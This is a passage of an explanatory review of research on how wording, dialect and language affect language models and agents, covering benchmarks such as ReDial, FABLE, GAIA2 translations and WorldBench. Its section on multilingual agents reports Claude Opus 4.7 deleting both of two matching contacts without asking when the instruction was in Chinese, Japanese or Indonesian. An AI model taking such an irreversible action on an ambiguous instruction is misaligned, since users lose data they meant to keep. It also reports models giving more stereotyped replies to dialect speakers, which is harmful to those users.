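| Everyday, no verb of obligation | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday, with one | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| About a duty, no verb of obligation | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| About a duty, with one | 4.17 | 4.95 |

GPT-4o's ratings depended almost entirely on the verb. The verb influenced people too, but they also considered the situation. In one of the study's examples, a father updates the emergency contacts at his children's school. People can see a duty there without the word "must" because they know what parents are responsible for.

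"You might want to take the pricing page out" contains no verb of obligation, so a model that judges obligation as GPT-4o did would tend to treat the manager's order as advice. This is an inference, because Park and colleagues didn't test softer verbs such as "could" or "might", and their models judged sentences rather than carrying them out. The effect of adding "must" on whether models judged that a person still had to comply also largely disappeared in 110 scenarios where something prevented the person from meeting an obligation.

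A study of coding agents provides some evidence about how wording affects actions. Developers often leave standing instructions in a file the agent reads at the start of each session. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a rule to such files for 86 programming tasks, requiring the agent to put a marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. They tried wording the rule as a direct order, as an order with a reason, as a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function...") and as a prohibition, then checked the finished code automatically.

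All four wordings impose the same duty, but the agents did not follow them equally often. Claude Opus 5 complied in 78.0% of cases when the duty was worded as a direct order and 64.2% when it was worded as a condition. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 71.6% and 35.6%. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a condition is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether it applies.

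People often make an order more polite by giving a reason for it. When Tsuchida and colleagues tested this, the effect depended on the model. Adding a reason made almost no difference to Opus 5, lowered Sonnet 5's compliance to 49.4%, and raised compliance from 6.7% to 20.4% for the open model gpt-oss-120b, which ran in different software. They tested one rule with one sentence per style, so they can't tell the effect of giving a reason from the effect of that particular sentence. They also didn't test "should" or "could". Still, a team that shares one instruction file among several agents can't assume that a more polite version will work equally well for all of them.

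### Is the difference only in the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. A scoring program may accept only one form of answer, so a model that replies with a correct synonym gets no credit. Other programs ignore the reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. If a reworded prompt changes how the model phrases its answer, the score can fall even though the answer is still correct.

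Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. They scored most of the results both with the usual programs and with a language model as judge. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions under the usual scoring. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point under the judge. The judge's scores also ranked the four open models much more consistently, raising the average correlation between versions from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order every time. On mathematics problems, a program that could recognise equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's.

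This is a serious problem for older studies that relied on rigid scoring, but a stable average doesn't mean that each answer is stable. In the same study, human checkers marked the replies to all 12 versions of a sample of questions. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. For the other 27%, at least one change in wording affected whether the answer was right. Such changes cancel out over a whole benchmark, but a person who asks once sees only one result.

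Hua and colleagues varied the instructions for answering questions, not the politeness of requests to agents. Researchers can check an agent's actions without having to interpret a reply. Chen and colleagues, whose email agents often left work unfinished when requests became hints, also rewrote the requests in formal, complete sentences without slang or contractions. Formal writing is not always polite, but many people use it with strangers and superiors. The formal wording lowered GPT-5.6-terra's success rate by 13.9 percentage points on ToolTalk and 12.2 on WorkBench, the two benchmarks that test actions. Casual wording had no significant effect on either.

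Formal wording had a large effect in the tests where the model had to act. When the same model only had to answer questions about emails, the effect was small and not significant. A language model judged those answers, which is the kind of flexible scoring that Hua and colleagues recommend.

Scoring actions can also be too strict. WorkBench counts a task as failed if one detail of the final database is wrong, so an agent could be marked wrong for a harmless difference in an email it sent. The clearest change was that the agent used no tool in 12.2% of WorkBench tasks with the formal wording, compared with 0.4% with the original. Some of those replies may have been sensible questions, but strict scoring would not explain the increase. KoPAS and the coding experiment also checked actions, so strict matching of written answers cannot explain their results.

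None of this proves that the politeness or formality itself made the difference. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons (2026)* shows how a small detail can look like a general effect of wording. Qwen2.5 72B used a tool in nearly every attempt under one wording of a task and in almost none under another. The wordings ended with different instructions about the format of the answer, and when the researchers gave them all the same ending, the difference disappeared. For two smaller models, much of the variation remained. To find out whether courtesy changes what an agent does, researchers would need to test several polite versions of each request, with the same verbs and the same instructions about the answer.

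## Do models answer less well in other dialects, and where does the gap begin?

Dialect can change the grammar of a request. In African American English (AAE), "she fun" is a complete sentence. Linguists call the missing "is" a zero copula, and Singaporean English has it too. Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in edited American writing, requires the "is". Researchers write most English tests of language models in SAE, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model handles the same questions in another variety.

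### A question that became a product search

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) audited Rufus, a shopping assistant that Amazon has offered to US customers since September 2024. They used a program called Multi-VALUE to convert questions that Amazon had suggested or had seen shoppers ask into AAE and into Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Multi-VALUE applies grammatical rules that linguists have recorded for each variety. They also made versions without capitals, then without punctuation, and finally with typing errors. They entered all 720 prompts in the Amazon app by hand.

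On the page for one jacket, Rufus answered "is this jacket machine washable?" with the fabric and the care instructions. When the researchers typed "this here jacket machine washable?", Rufus showed links to other jackets. Other products gave similar results. Rufus gave a wrong answer to 6 of the 108 prompts that included the verb, but it ran a product search for 25 of the 36 that left it out.

Rufus had the answer on the page and gave it when the question included the verb, so it misunderstood what the customer wanted. Some shoppers who type "jacket machine washable" want a search, so this is a specification failure as well as a poor answer. The prompts without the verb were versions of only a few questions, so the exact rate is uncertain.

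Overall, Rufus made significantly more errors on AAE, Indian and Singaporean prompts than on SAE ones. The missing verb can't explain all of these gaps, because it isn't common in Indian English. Typing errors widened the gaps. Amazon was still testing Rufus at the time, and training it to expect a missing "is" could have removed the most obvious failure.

### Reasoning problems rewritten by AAE speakers

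Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, had people do the converting. Their test, ReDial, has 1,216 pairs of questions from seven existing benchmarks in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote the questions so that they would sound natural, leaving numbers, names and code alone. Other AAE speakers checked that the results sounded right, and people who didn't speak AAE checked that the essential information was still there. These are some of the scores:

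| Model | SAE | AAE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | −6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | −0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% | −11.4 |

Averaged over all the models, scores fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Llama 3 8B was the only model whose drop was not statistically significant.

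Most of GPT-4o's drop in AAE came from one kind of question, planning. These questions list the steps of a task, such as going fishing for the first time, with the time each step takes and the order the steps must follow. The model has to work out the shortest total time. GPT-4o got 78.3% of these right in SAE and 31.2% in AAE, which accounts for about 113 of the 141 correct answers it lost overall. On the other 976 questions, its score fell by about three percentage points.

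Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its planning score in AAE to 66.2% but barely changed its score in SAE. This may be because GPT-4o already worked through the steps when the question was in SAE, but more often answered at once when it was in AAE. If so, it may have understood the AAE questions but worked through fewer steps before answering.

Other errors were clearer misreadings. One AAE prompt included "you gon' write a python function, python_function". GPT-4o took this as a general statement, not as an instruction to name the function python_function. A correct program with the wrong name would fail the automatic tests. The prompts also included instructions for marking the final answer, in which the rewriters often replaced "encode" with "wrap it up". Lin and colleagues found that such phrases helped predict where GPT-4o's scores dropped. Some answers scored as wrong may therefore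 have been correct but outside the place the scoring program checked.

GPT-4o also answered some questions badly without misreading the request. One question was how many more movies than books there were in a series with 8 books and 10 movies. It also included how many of them the reader had read and watched. GPT-4o ignored these irrelevant numbers when the question was in SAE but not when it was in AAE.

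In another case, the rewriting may be at fault. A seller sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and the AAE version adds that on Sunday he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday, which Lin and colleagues count as an error. Many readers would take it the same way, which would make the question contradict itself.

The researchers also asked models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering. This raised scores in both varieties, but AAE scores with rephrasing were still lower than SAE scores without it. The result doesn't show whether models were misreading AAE, because a model that misreads a question will carry the mistake into its rephrasing. People would have to check the rephrasings to find out. If a rephrasing was faithful but the answer was still wrong, the error would have come from how the model worked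 out the answer.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest was o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Its scores in the two varieties were within three points of each other on six of the seven benchmarks. On the seventh, a set of logic questions called LogicBench, its score fell from 81% to 71.5%. Lin and colleagues point out that double negatives caused trouble in the logic tasks. In AAE, "He don't take no breaks" means that he takes none, but under the rules of formal logic it means that he takes some. That may explain part of o1's remaining gap. The leading models of 2026 also reason before they answer, so GPT-4o's result is a poor guide to them.

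### What happens when a program changes the grammar

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used Multi-VALUE to convert three large sets of exam and search questions into six dialects, then tested three small models, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. The main results cover only the questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE. In AAE and Singaporean English, scores on those questions fell by between 5 and 22 percentage points on two of the sets, and by less than 4 on the third, an easier set of science questions.

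The drops were much smaller across the full set of questions, as the figures for Singaporean English show. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, and MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Test | SAE | Singaporean English | Drop, all questions | Drop, questions right in SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | BoolQ | 71.3% | 66.5% | 4.8 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 2B | MMLU | 34.1% | 34.1% | 0.0 | 21.6 |
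| Mistral 7B | BoolQ | 85.4% | 79.8% | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 61.3% | 58.5% | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | BoolQ | 87.7% | 84.6% | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 71.5% | 68.7% | 2.8 | 11.2 |

Gemma 2B's results show why the two kinds of figure differ. Its accuracy on MMLU was not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, so many of its correct answers were lucky. Any change of wording will turn some lucky answers into wrong ones, and a researcher who looks only at answers that were right at first will see only losses. Gemma's gains on questions it had first got wrong completely offset its losses. For GPT-4o mini on MMLU, about 8 of every 100 answers went from right to wrong and about 5 went from wrong to right.

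Pan and colleagues chose the narrower measure because it picks out questions that a model can answer in SAE but not in dialect, which is a fair way to describe poor service. But to attribute the whole drop on those questions to dialect, they would need to know how many answers also change when someone rewords the question within SAE, and Hua and colleagues' results suggest that quite a few would. The drop over all questions is therefore the better estimate of how much dialect lowers accuracy, and for the small models in this table it is between 0 and 6 points.

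The researchers also applied grammatical rules one at a time. Three had large effects: the zero copula (omitting "is" or "are"), "y'all" for "you", and "it's" for SAE "there's". Each accounted for at least 45% of the drop that the full dialect produced on the questions where it applied. Using "it's" for "there's" might well mislead a reader who doesn't know the construction. But replacing "you" with "y'all" hardly changes the meaning of an exam question, so the changed answers there look more like instability than misreading.

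### How close are the rewritten prompts to real ones?

Scores fall further when people rewrite questions in AAE than when a program converts them by rule. Lin and colleagues used Multi-VALUE, a rule-based converter, on their own questions and found that scores generally fell as they added more AAE features. Even with every possible feature added, the drop was smaller than with the human versions for four of the five models. They also added misspellings to the SAE questions until the text was as hard for the models to predict as the AAE versions. The larger models did better on the misspelled questions than on the AAE versions, so unfamiliar-looking text does not fully explain the drop. People who rewrite a question change its phrases and manner of address as well as its grammar, and a rule-based program will miss much of that.

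People who are asked to write in dialect may also use more of it than they otherwise would. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) uses 100 short excerpts from recorded interviews between AAE speakers and African American interviewers they knew well. A linguist checked the excerpts for five well-known grammatical features, including the zero copula, and found none of them in 37 excerpts. No feature appeared in more than 32 of the 500 turns. Dialect features are far more frequent in the published ReDial examples, which include sentences such as "What the shortest time be to knock this task out?" The two can't be compared exactly, because the linguist counted only grammar and people don't write to a chatbot the way they speak to a friend. Still, ReDial may overstate the gap on a typical AAE speaker's prompts,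 while rule-based tests miss some of what makes those prompts difficult.

Gaps also appear in natural conversation. According to *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2025) found that models were consistently worse at predicting a target word in real Indian English dialogues than in US English ones. Researchers still lack a large set of prompts that dialect speakers wrote for their own purposes, with a record of what they wanted.

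### Fluency is a different matter from dialect

Unlike a zero copula, which follows the rules of AAE, a learner's slip breaks the rules of the variety the learner is aiming at. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied such slips in *Lost in Translation*. They collected real prompts for writing tasks, such as drafting an email or editing a text, and had a language model translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of fluency. Their dataset, FABLE, has 190,911 English versions, each with target levels from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation).

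Thirty-four open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered a sample of 5,000 versions of the prompts. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 5, using a good translation of each prompt as a guide to what the user had meant. Scores were 0.04 to 0.14 points higher when one of the qualities that mattered was one level higher. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher, so one level of fluency could make up to two thirds as much difference as that increase in size.

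The models seldom copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but they tended to match the prompt's organisation and vocabulary. A person who writes a loosely organised request for a cover letter may therefore get a loosely organised letter, which is a worse response even though the model interpreted the request correctly.

Part of the effect probably comes from missing information. The instructions for the lowest content level called for vague or insufficient ideas, and a vague request lacks detail in any language variety. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of prompts with closely matched meanings. In these pairs, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still improved the replies, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones. FABLE therefore gives little reason to think that unusual grammar alone makes answers worse, although Multi-VALUE mainly changes grammar.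 The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55).

### How American English becomes the default

Some of the difference between varieties is present before anyone types a prompt. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) followed American and British English through the stages of building a model. They compiled 1,813 matched pairs of forms that differ either in spelling, like "color" and "colour", or in the word itself.

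They first counted these forms in training data. A model learns most of its language in pretraining, from huge collections of web pages and books. American forms outnumbered British ones in all six collections they checked. American spellings made up 73% in Wikipedia and 87% in a collection of books. In post-training, developers use example conversations and people's ratings of replies to turn the model into an assistant. Across 21 public datasets for this stage, 76% of the nearly 29 million forms they counted were American, and no dataset had a British majority.

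Before text reaches a model, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces called tokens, giving common strings a token of their own. Where American and British English use different words, GPT-4o's tokeniser needed an average of 2.21 tokens for the American word and 2.57 for the British one. Where they spell the same word differently, the averages were closer, at 2.65 and 2.77. Developers also reuse one another's tokenisers. StableLM 2, from a British company, splits every word tested the same way as GPT-4.

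Nayeem and Rafiei then measured how strongly models expect each form. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and calculated a prediction cost for each:

cost(x) = −(1/n) × [ln p(t1) + ln p(t2 | t1) + … + ln p(tn | t1, …, tn−1)]

The sentence x has n tokens, t1 to tn, and each p is the probability that the model gave to a token after seeing the ones before it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so a higher sum means that the model gave the sentence a lower probability. The main comparison used only pairs with the same number of tokens, so the difference can't come from one sentence being split into more tokens. The British sentence had the higher sum on average in all ten models tested. The ten were five models, each tested before and after post-training, and the gap was larger after post-training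 in all five. This fits the public datasets' lean toward American English, but it doesn't prove that post-training caused the increase. Reward models, which many developers use in post-training, can also score one dialect higher than another.

The same preference appeared in what models wrote. When GPT-4o was asked to answer encyclopedia-style questions in English, a classifier labelled 79% of its replies American, and still 45% when it was asked for British English. On more casual questions, the share fell from 77% to 35%. StableLM 2's share barely changed on the encyclopedia-style questions, from 74% to 70%.

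These measurements explain why a model writes "color" unprompted, but they don't show that it misunderstands "colour". They count forms rather than meanings, so they can't show how often "first floor" in the training text means one storey up. British forms still make up roughly a quarter of collections with billions of words, which should be enough for a model to learn both meanings of "table" or "pants". It is more likely to have trouble choosing between them, and a model that leans American will tend to choose the American meaning when it has no other evidence.

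The scarcity of good training examples may be a more basic problem for AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues cite Deas and colleagues (2025), who found that much of the AAE in training data is performative and that ordinary spoken dialogue is underrepresented. Harvey and colleagues add that developers' filters for harmful text remove a disproportionate share of writing by and about minorities.

### Can models tell which variety a person is using?

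*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that is told, "Please purchase red pants size medium." An American customer wants trousers and a British one wants underwear. The customer's dialect isn't clear from that sentence, but there may have been clues earlier in the conversation. An agent that misses them has no good way to choose between the two meanings, even if it knows both.

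Oh and colleagues built a benchmark to test how well models use such clues. They generated conversations in American English and converted them into eight other national varieties, using rules for vocabulary, spelling and grammar that native speakers had checked. Seventeen models then had to pick the right variety from a list. The best were right about 70% of the time on average. They tended to label Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British.

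Canadian English was the hardest to identify, and no model got it right even 40% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 was right in 33% of cases and chose American in 31%. The large Qwen3 model was right in 15% and chose American in 69%. This mistake would often be harmless, since Canadians and Americans share most of their vocabulary. But Canada's Parliament uses "table" in the British sense, so an agent that mistook a Canadian official for an American could remove a document from the agenda when asked to table it.

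The models in this test date from 2025, and training can improve them. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on the generated conversations raised its accuracy from about 30% to about 90% on new generated conversations with a single exchange, but only from 38.9% to 58.3% on real texts from six countries. The generated conversations all follow one set of rules, so a model can partly learn those rules instead of the language varieties.

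Models can recognise a particular dialect feature more easily than they can place a speaker. In the experiment on recorded AAE, De Timmerman and colleagues asked models whether each excerpt contained a given feature. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missed features and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 when it reasoned first and 0.69 when it didn't. A model of that kind can evidently spot a missing "is" when told to look for one, but the test doesn't show whether it would do so unprompted or act on it correctly.

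A correct label wouldn't always settle the meaning either, since YouGov found Britons divided over "I hear what you say". A partial clue can also mislead. A customer who writes "colour" is probably not American, but could be from Canada or Australia, where people usually call trousers "pants". As with the technician's fault report, an agent would do better to keep several possibilities open.

### The risk of guessing where someone is from

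A model that infers a speaker's background from their dialect may also stereotype people who speak that way. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers of each to rate the replies. For GPT-3.5's ordinary replies, ratings for the eight varieties other than standard American and British English were 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension.

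The researchers then told the models to match the style of the message. GPT-3.5's replies became more stereotyped and showed less understanding. GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 and seemed warmer, but its replies were 18% more stereotyped.

These models are now old, and the messages differed in more than dialect. The American and British ones came from Reddit, the Singaporean ones from text messages and the Nigerian ones from personal letters. Some of the differences in ratings could come from what people were writing about, or from how different groups of raters use a scale. The experiment also tested deliberate imitation, which is a different task from working out what someone means.

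Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested models for hidden associations by showing them pairs of tweets, one in AAE and one in SAE, and asking about the author. The models linked the AAE tweets with less prestigious jobs and more criminality. Harvey and colleagues object that the pairs differed in more than dialect. The crowdworkers who wrote the SAE versions also made them more formal, and in over 10% of pairs the AAE tweet had more swear words. Some of the bias may therefore be a reaction to swearing or informality, but it would still affect people who ordinarily write that way.

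A model can understand a dialect without writing in it. Linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues judged that models should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's grammatical features in their own replies, depending on the dialect. In a separate comparison, native speakers of six varieties preferred replies that followed this advice in about 81% of cases and replies with the full range of features in 4%. De Timmerman and colleagues consider it a shortcoming that models use less AAE than the people they are talking to, but they also cite a study in which AAE speakers rated text chatbots lower the more AAE features the replies contained.

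A shopping agent asked for "pants" needs to know only whether the customer means trousers or underwear. Checking the category of the customer's earlier purchases, or asking a one-line question, will often settle this more reliably than relying on grammar, and neither involves guessing the customer's race, class or education.

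## What goes wrong when agents act on instructions from other languages and places?

In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, a noun can have the same form for one thing or several, so speakers don't have to choose between "contact" and "contacts" as English speakers do. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which this difference seems to have decided whether an agent deleted two contacts or none.

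An agent, Claude Opus 4.7, received the instruction "Delete my contact from the US" on a simulated phone whose address book held two contacts from the US. It tried the task three times in each language. In English, it noticed the problem every time, deleted nothing and asked the user. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, it deleted both contacts and failed all three attempts.

### How a missing plural can delete a contact

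In the English sentence, "delete" is the action and "from the US" specifies which contacts to look for. The singular "contact" means one person. "My" works much like "the" here, because people normally say "my contact from the US" only if they believe that exactly one person fits. The agent finds two such people in the address book and detects a conflict with the wording. It can't follow the instruction without choosing between them, so it has a reason to stop.

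An Indonesian speaker might write *Hapus kontak saya dari AS*, which is word for word "delete contact my from US". *Kontak* can mean one contact or several, and there is no article to show which. If the agent finds two matching contacts, deleting both is one way to follow the instruction. Chinese and Japanese speakers can also leave the number open. All three languages have words for "one" and "all", but their grammar doesn't require them.

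Spanish has separate singular and plural forms, and the agent passed two of its three attempts in Spanish. In the third, it found only one of the two contacts, so it saw no conflict.

The English instruction contradicts the address book, while the Indonesian one is underspecified. An English speaker whose dialect allows dropping the plural ending could cause the same problem with "delete the old draft", though Caciolai and colleagues didn't test any such dialect. Their explanation fits the results, but it rests on one instruction, one agent and three attempts per language. They could easily check it by adding the word for "one" to the Indonesian sentence and rerunning the task, but they don't report doing so.

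### Seven agents in ten languages

The deletion case comes from a much larger test. GAIA2, an existing English benchmark, gives an agent a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, and a task to do for the phone's owner. A program called the verifier compares every action that changes something with the actions the task requires. A language model judges any free text, such as the wording of an email.

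Caciolai and colleagues used the open model Gemma 4 to translate 640 tasks and the contents of the phones into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They also built a table of recurring names and terms, so that a task would not mention an event that the translated calendar called something else. Seven agents tried each task three times, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed:

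| Agent | English | Average of the ten other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Claude Opus 4.7's gap was 14.0 points when each attempt counted separately and 17.5 points when all three had to pass. The agent could usually find the solution in another language, but it did so much less reliably, which matters because users rarely get three attempts.

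Scores fell most in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, partly because names in these languages can appear in two scripts. The agent might search for a name in Chinese characters when the phone stored it in Latin letters, find nothing and give up. It often mentioned both spellings in its reasoning but didn't try both. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that searching for only one spelling lowered Claude Opus 4.7's scores in these languages by about two points.

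Larger models did not close the gap between English and the other languages. Among four sizes of an earlier model, Qwen3.5, the gap was 8.1 points for the smallest and 12.7 for the largest, partly because the larger models scored higher in every language. The smallest model scored about 55% as high in the other languages as in English, and the largest about 60%, so the relative gap narrowed slightly at best. In a test with Italian, Japanese and Turkish, raising Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning setting from high to very high reduced its average gap only from 9.2 to 7.8 points.

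For the three agents the researchers examined in detail, the share of tool calls that changed something fell slightly outside English, so deleting too much was not the general pattern. The share went from 32.1% to 29.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 30.5% to 28.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 29.3% to 28.0% for Kimi 2.6. The agents used more of their calls to search and browse. Caciolai and colleagues interpret this as hesitancy, but an agent that has trouble finding a name will also search more, even if it is sure about the instruction.

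### What caused the gap

A lower score in another language can come from the agent, the translation or the grader. To separate them, Caciolai and colleagues had a language model examine a sample of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and compare each with a successful English attempt at the same task. They attribute 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to the translation and 10% to the grader. These shares describe only Claude Opus 4.7.

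Translation errors caused 59% of failures on tasks that the agent never solved in the other language, but only 12% on tasks that it sometimes solved. This is because a bad translation tends to spoil every attempt, while an agent's mistake may not recur. A researcher who sampled only tasks that the agent never solved would therefore have blamed translation for most of the gap.

Some of the translation errors were plain mistakes. One task asked about "events whose titles begin with 'Research'". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles, so the agent filtered by people's jobs and found nothing. Another task asked which cities the user had "booked a cab to" that month. The Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian versions left out the "to", and the agent included a city where a taxi had only picked the user up.

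Other failures were clearly the agent's fault. In one Spanish attempt, the agent had to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email a broker. It mentioned the saving step in its reasoning but then skipped it.

The grader also made mistakes. It rejected a correct Spanish email for spelling "Dupont" as "Dupon", although the agent had never written "Dupon". In Japanese, it failed two attempts for leaving out a unit of currency but passed a third that also left it out.

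The verifier also counts actions strictly. An agent that leaves a guest out of a calendar event, then deletes the event and creates it again correctly, fails because it has taken more actions than required. Caciolai and colleagues admit that such failures are largely a product of the scoring, but they classify them as agent errors. Wrong action counts made up 10.6 points of the 17-point rise in Claude Opus 4.7's failure rate outside English. Some of these failures were real errors, like the second deleted contact, but the 55% attributed to the agent probably includes some harmless corrections.

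Five linguists checked 140 of the automatic labels and agreed with 91% of them. They saw each label before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree. In Japanese, they accepted only 15 of 22 labels, and in several of their corrections they attributed the failure to the translation instead of the agent.

Caciolai and colleagues also estimate that bad translation made only 6.4% of task-language combinations impossible to solve. This estimate doesn't count tasks that became harder or more ambiguous. The Indonesian version of the "titles" task also used the wrong word, one for a person's title, but the agent guessed the intended meaning and solved the task.

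### Who is at fault for the deleted contacts?

Caciolai and colleagues classify the deletion case as a translation defect, because their rules attribute an agent's mistake to the translation if a faulty translation led to it. But in their introduction, they list the loss of articles and plurals among the agent's failures and say that it led to the most consequential unwanted actions.

Both classifications make sense because they are answers to different questions. The English task tests whether the agent notices a conflict between the instruction and the address book. The translation removes that conflict, which makes the test unfair as a comparison with English.

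An Indonesian user who had forgotten about the second American contact could write the same sentence without a translator. The agent would then delete a contact the user wanted to keep, and its reply that it had deleted the contact would sound correct.

An Indonesian speaker might still accept the agent's reading, since a user who wanted both contacts gone could write the same sentence. This makes the case a specification failure. But the agent had good reasons to check, because two people matched, the sentence didn't give a number, and the deletion was irreversible. A user who wanted both contacts deleted would have lost only the time it takes to answer "both". The agent asked in every English attempt, so it could ask, but it seems to have done so only when the grammar made the problem obvious.

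Native speakers could help settle the classification. Researchers could ask them to write the request as a user who believes there is only one American contact. If most wrote the translator's sentence, the translation would be faithful, and the agent would need to handle it. If most added "one" or the person's name, the translation would have dropped something that real users supply. The same exercise could move other cases between the 35% and 55% groups.

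### Writing values in the wrong country's style

Translated tasks can also keep too much of their original setting. A French speaker may have to deal with dollars or American addresses that would never appear in their own work. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by creating tasks separately for each place. It has 1,600 tasks, 200 for each of eight settings: American English, British English, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. People wrote 80 initial tasks for each setting, and an automated process used them as examples to produce more in the same language. Residents of each country then checked whether the tasks were realistic.

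In one French task, an administrator in Lyon asks the agent to check a colleague's travel claim, update a spreadsheet and email the approved amount to the treasurer. The colleague drove 112 kilometres at €0.38 each, which comes to €42.56. In French, people write this as 42,56, and the checking program accepts the amount only with a comma.

A task counts as a success only if the agent does everything required and leaves all other files unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average success rate of nine agents, at 49.2%. It succeeded on 58.4% of the American tasks, 56.8% of the British tasks, between 46% and 50% of the tasks in each of the other European languages, and 38.6% of the Chinese tasks.

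Ranaldi and colleagues read 400 failed attempts and sorted them into six kinds of error. In one kind, the agent wrote a value in the wrong locale's format, such as an American-style date in an Italian document. This error accounted for 6.8% of failures in English, 21.4% in the other languages and 26.9% in Chinese. The shares of the other five kinds differed much less between English and the other languages.

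These are shares of failures, not of all tasks. Across the nine agents, about 64% of attempts failed in English and 71% in the other languages. If the 400 failures were typical, agents used the wrong locale's style in roughly 4 of every 100 English tasks and 15 of every 100 tasks in other languages. That difference is larger than the seven-point gap in overall success, which supports the researchers' view that such errors are the main reason for the gap.

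In most of these cases the agent had understood the instruction. In a variant of one Italian task, it found the correct outstanding balance, which an Italian would write as 1.250,50, but used another country's number format when it put the balance in a letter. The user hadn't said which format to use.

How much harm a wrong format does depends on the value. The French treasurer would almost certainly understand 42.56 and at most find it careless. But an Italian reads 1.250 as one thousand two hundred and fifty, and an American reads it as one and a quarter. A date such as 04/05 can mislead in the same way. The benchmark counts a harmless decimal point and a misleading date alike, so the 21.4% doesn't show how often someone would have acted on a wrong number or day.

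### Why the eight settings are hard to compare

Ranaldi and colleagues caution against treating the gaps in scores between settings as the effect of language alone, because no task in one setting has an exact counterpart in another. They gave all eight settings the same number of tasks and matched their overall mix of topics, applications, types of check and lengths of solution, but two tasks that each take three steps can still differ in difficulty. Correcting a figure in a Chinese tax record might be harder than correcting one in an American expense sheet for reasons unrelated to language. If the Chinese set contained more hard tasks, Chinese scores would be lower even for an agent that handled both languages equally well.

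Every agent's score in the British English setting was within two points of its score in the American one. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the agents understood British usage equally well, because the two settings had different tasks, and few of them may have depended on words or conventions that differ between British and American English.

Most agents did best in English on both WorldBench and the translated benchmark from Caciolai and colleagues. The translated benchmark uses the same task in every language, though translation may change the task's meaning. WorldBench uses untranslated tasks that differ from place to place. Neither translation nor differences between tasks is therefore likely to explain the whole gap between English and other languages.

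### The right tool with the wrong language

To use a tool, an agent names it and fills in a set of values, called arguments. If a customer writes *Añade pan sin gluten a mi pedido*, Spanish for "Add gluten-free bread to my order", an agent may correctly choose the tool that adds an item but enter "gluten-free bread" in English. The agent has understood the customer, but a shop with a Spanish catalogue may have no product by that name. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) call this argument language mismatch, which they define as a value in a different language from the correct one. The correct language is normally the user's own, unless the tool requires another.

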